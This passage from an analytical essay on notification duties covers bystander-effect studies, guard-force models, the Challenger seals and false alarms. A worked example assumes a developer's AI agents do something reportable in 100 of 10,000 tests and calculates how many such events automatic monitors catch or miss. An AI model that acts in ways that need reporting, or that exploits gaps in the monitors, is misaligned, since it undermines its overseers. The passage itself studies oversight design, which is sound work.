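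Falls of that size can happen, at least in a laboratory. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers began to choke and call for help as if having a seizure. Each student believed that nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear him. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell somebody.

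Of the participants who thought they were alone, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. This fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Everyone who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those in the largest group never did.

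The victim needs only one person to act, so the researchers also gave a formula for the chance that at least one person in a group would help. The last column applies this formula to their figures for the end of the seizure.

| People who could hear | Share of individuals who reported by the end of the seizure | Chance that at least one would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
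| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Five witnesses were about as good as one, but slower. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had roughly a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had none. The smallest and largest groups had only 13 students each, so the close agreement in the last column is partly luck. Still, the experiment suggests that relying on others can cancel the whole benefit of having more people.

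The students who did not act were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They also told the researchers that the presence of others had not affected them, although the results showed that it had. An organisation that asks its staff whether they relied on a colleague to report something should be cautious about the answer.

Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), studied 219 security camera recordings of public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and an average of 3.76 people intervened per incident. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. One extra person makes a small difference (odds of 10 to 1 would become 11 to 1, raising the probability from 90.9% to 91.7%),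 but the effect compounds in a crowd.

The two findings are compatible. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than a quarter of them intervened, but there were enough people that somebody usually acted. The bystanders could also see whether anyone else had stepped in, which Darley and Latané had deliberately prevented.

Most notification duties are more like the laboratory case than the street fights. Only a few people know about the event, and they often can't tell whether a colleague has filed a report. A fight is also much easier to recognise than a raised antibody level or a strange entry in a log. The street study is a good reason not to assume that shared duties always fail, but it does not show that they work in an office.

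An organisation can reduce the problem by letting staff see which events already have a report. Nuclear law goes further, as its "actual knowledge" clause does not excuse directors who only assume that someone else has told the regulator.

### How quickly effort falls

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the benefit of adding guards depends on how much each addition reduces the effectiveness of the others. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. In Bunn's version, each addition instead cuts effectiveness by 15% of its current level, so it never reaches zero. On these assumptions, Sagan's model gives the best protection with two guards, at about 84%, while Bunn's version reaches about 92% with five. If each addition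 cuts effectiveness by only 5%, protection soon approaches 100%.

Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which version was closest to reality. He added that having more colleagues can make each person more effective. Guards at some plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, whistleblowers have good reason to fear acting alone, so a controller may be more likely to report an error if a second controller is willing to confirm it.

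Ghaffarzadegan later put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, infiltrators made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking aggravated this. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation helps work out what Sagan's assumptions imply, but it is not evidence that real guards behave this way.

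Organisations could collect better evidence about notification. American nuclear sites already run mock attacks, and Bunn suggested using them to see how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A company could likewise plant harmless test events in its logs, give some to one reviewer and others to two, and count how many are reported under each arrangement. The reviewers must not know which events are tests, or they may be more careful than usual with them.

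### Trusting the backup too much

Sagan's main example of overconfidence is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if hot gas got past the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried about how the cold would affect the seals. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, and the cold then disabled both seals.

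The managers' statements show that the backup seal reassured them, and that they did not consider that one cause could make both seals fail. Other explanations of the launch decision are possible. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules had gradually made dangerous flights seem acceptable.

The nuclear industry's case against "duplicative" telephone notices carries a similar risk, because the industry cites the resident inspector, who is a backup to those notices, as a reason to remove them. Cruise relied too heavily on its video. Its staff did not intend to mention a fact that the video showed, so disclosing it depended on a call that kept failing.

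### The cost of false alarms

Every added trigger also produces some reports about events that turn out not to matter, and somebody has to read them. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, and its agents do something reportable in 100 of them. An automatic monitor catches 60 of the 100 but also flags 2% of the harmless tests, which makes 198 false alarms. Any further monitors perform equally well and make unrelated mistakes. The authority that receives the alerts can investigate 300 a year and chooses them at random.

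| Monitors | Real events flagged | False alarms | Real events investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 198 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 392 | 53 |
| 3 | 94 | 582 | 42 |

The second monitor finds 24 more real events but adds 194 false alarms, or about 8 per extra event. The third adds about 20 false alarms per extra event, because most of the real events already have an alert. With its capacity fixed at 300, the authority investigates fewer real events with three monitors than with one. These results assume that the monitors' errors are unrelated, which is the most favourable assumption. If the monitors tended to miss the same events, adding more of them would help even less.

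The air traffic investigators addressed this problem with a cut-off, which is easy to apply but works well only if the measure it uses is a good guide to danger.

False alarms also make people doubt real ones. When a British airliner developed engine trouble near Kegworth in 1989, the pilots shut down the wrong engine. Downer notes that a pilot disregarded vibration gauges that indicated the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for unreliability. Rare and serious events are especially likely to look like false alarms. The aviation industry had once taught pilots to assume an instrument fault if all four engines of a jumbo jet appeared to have failed, but in 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four on a British Airways flight over the Indian Ocean.

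A second trigger can help with this problem as well as cause it, because an alert that both sources raise is more likely to be genuine. In the example above, two monitors would both flag 36 of the real events but only about 4 of the harmless tests. Alerts from one monitor working alone are genuine 23% of the time, compared with 90% for alerts that both monitors raise. If the authority investigates the 40 double alerts first and spends the rest of its time on the others, it reaches about 65 real events, compared with 60 if it had only one monitor and 53 if it chose among the two monitors' alerts at random.

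The benefit disappears if both monitors react to the same harmless behaviour, because their agreement is then very little evidence of a real incident. The authority also has to know that two reports concern the same event, which is often unclear when a developer and a victim describe it in different terms. A shared reference number, like the one the US road safety regulator encourages, would help. So would requiring every notice to give the exact time of the event and the address of the system involved, which both sides can check against their own logs.
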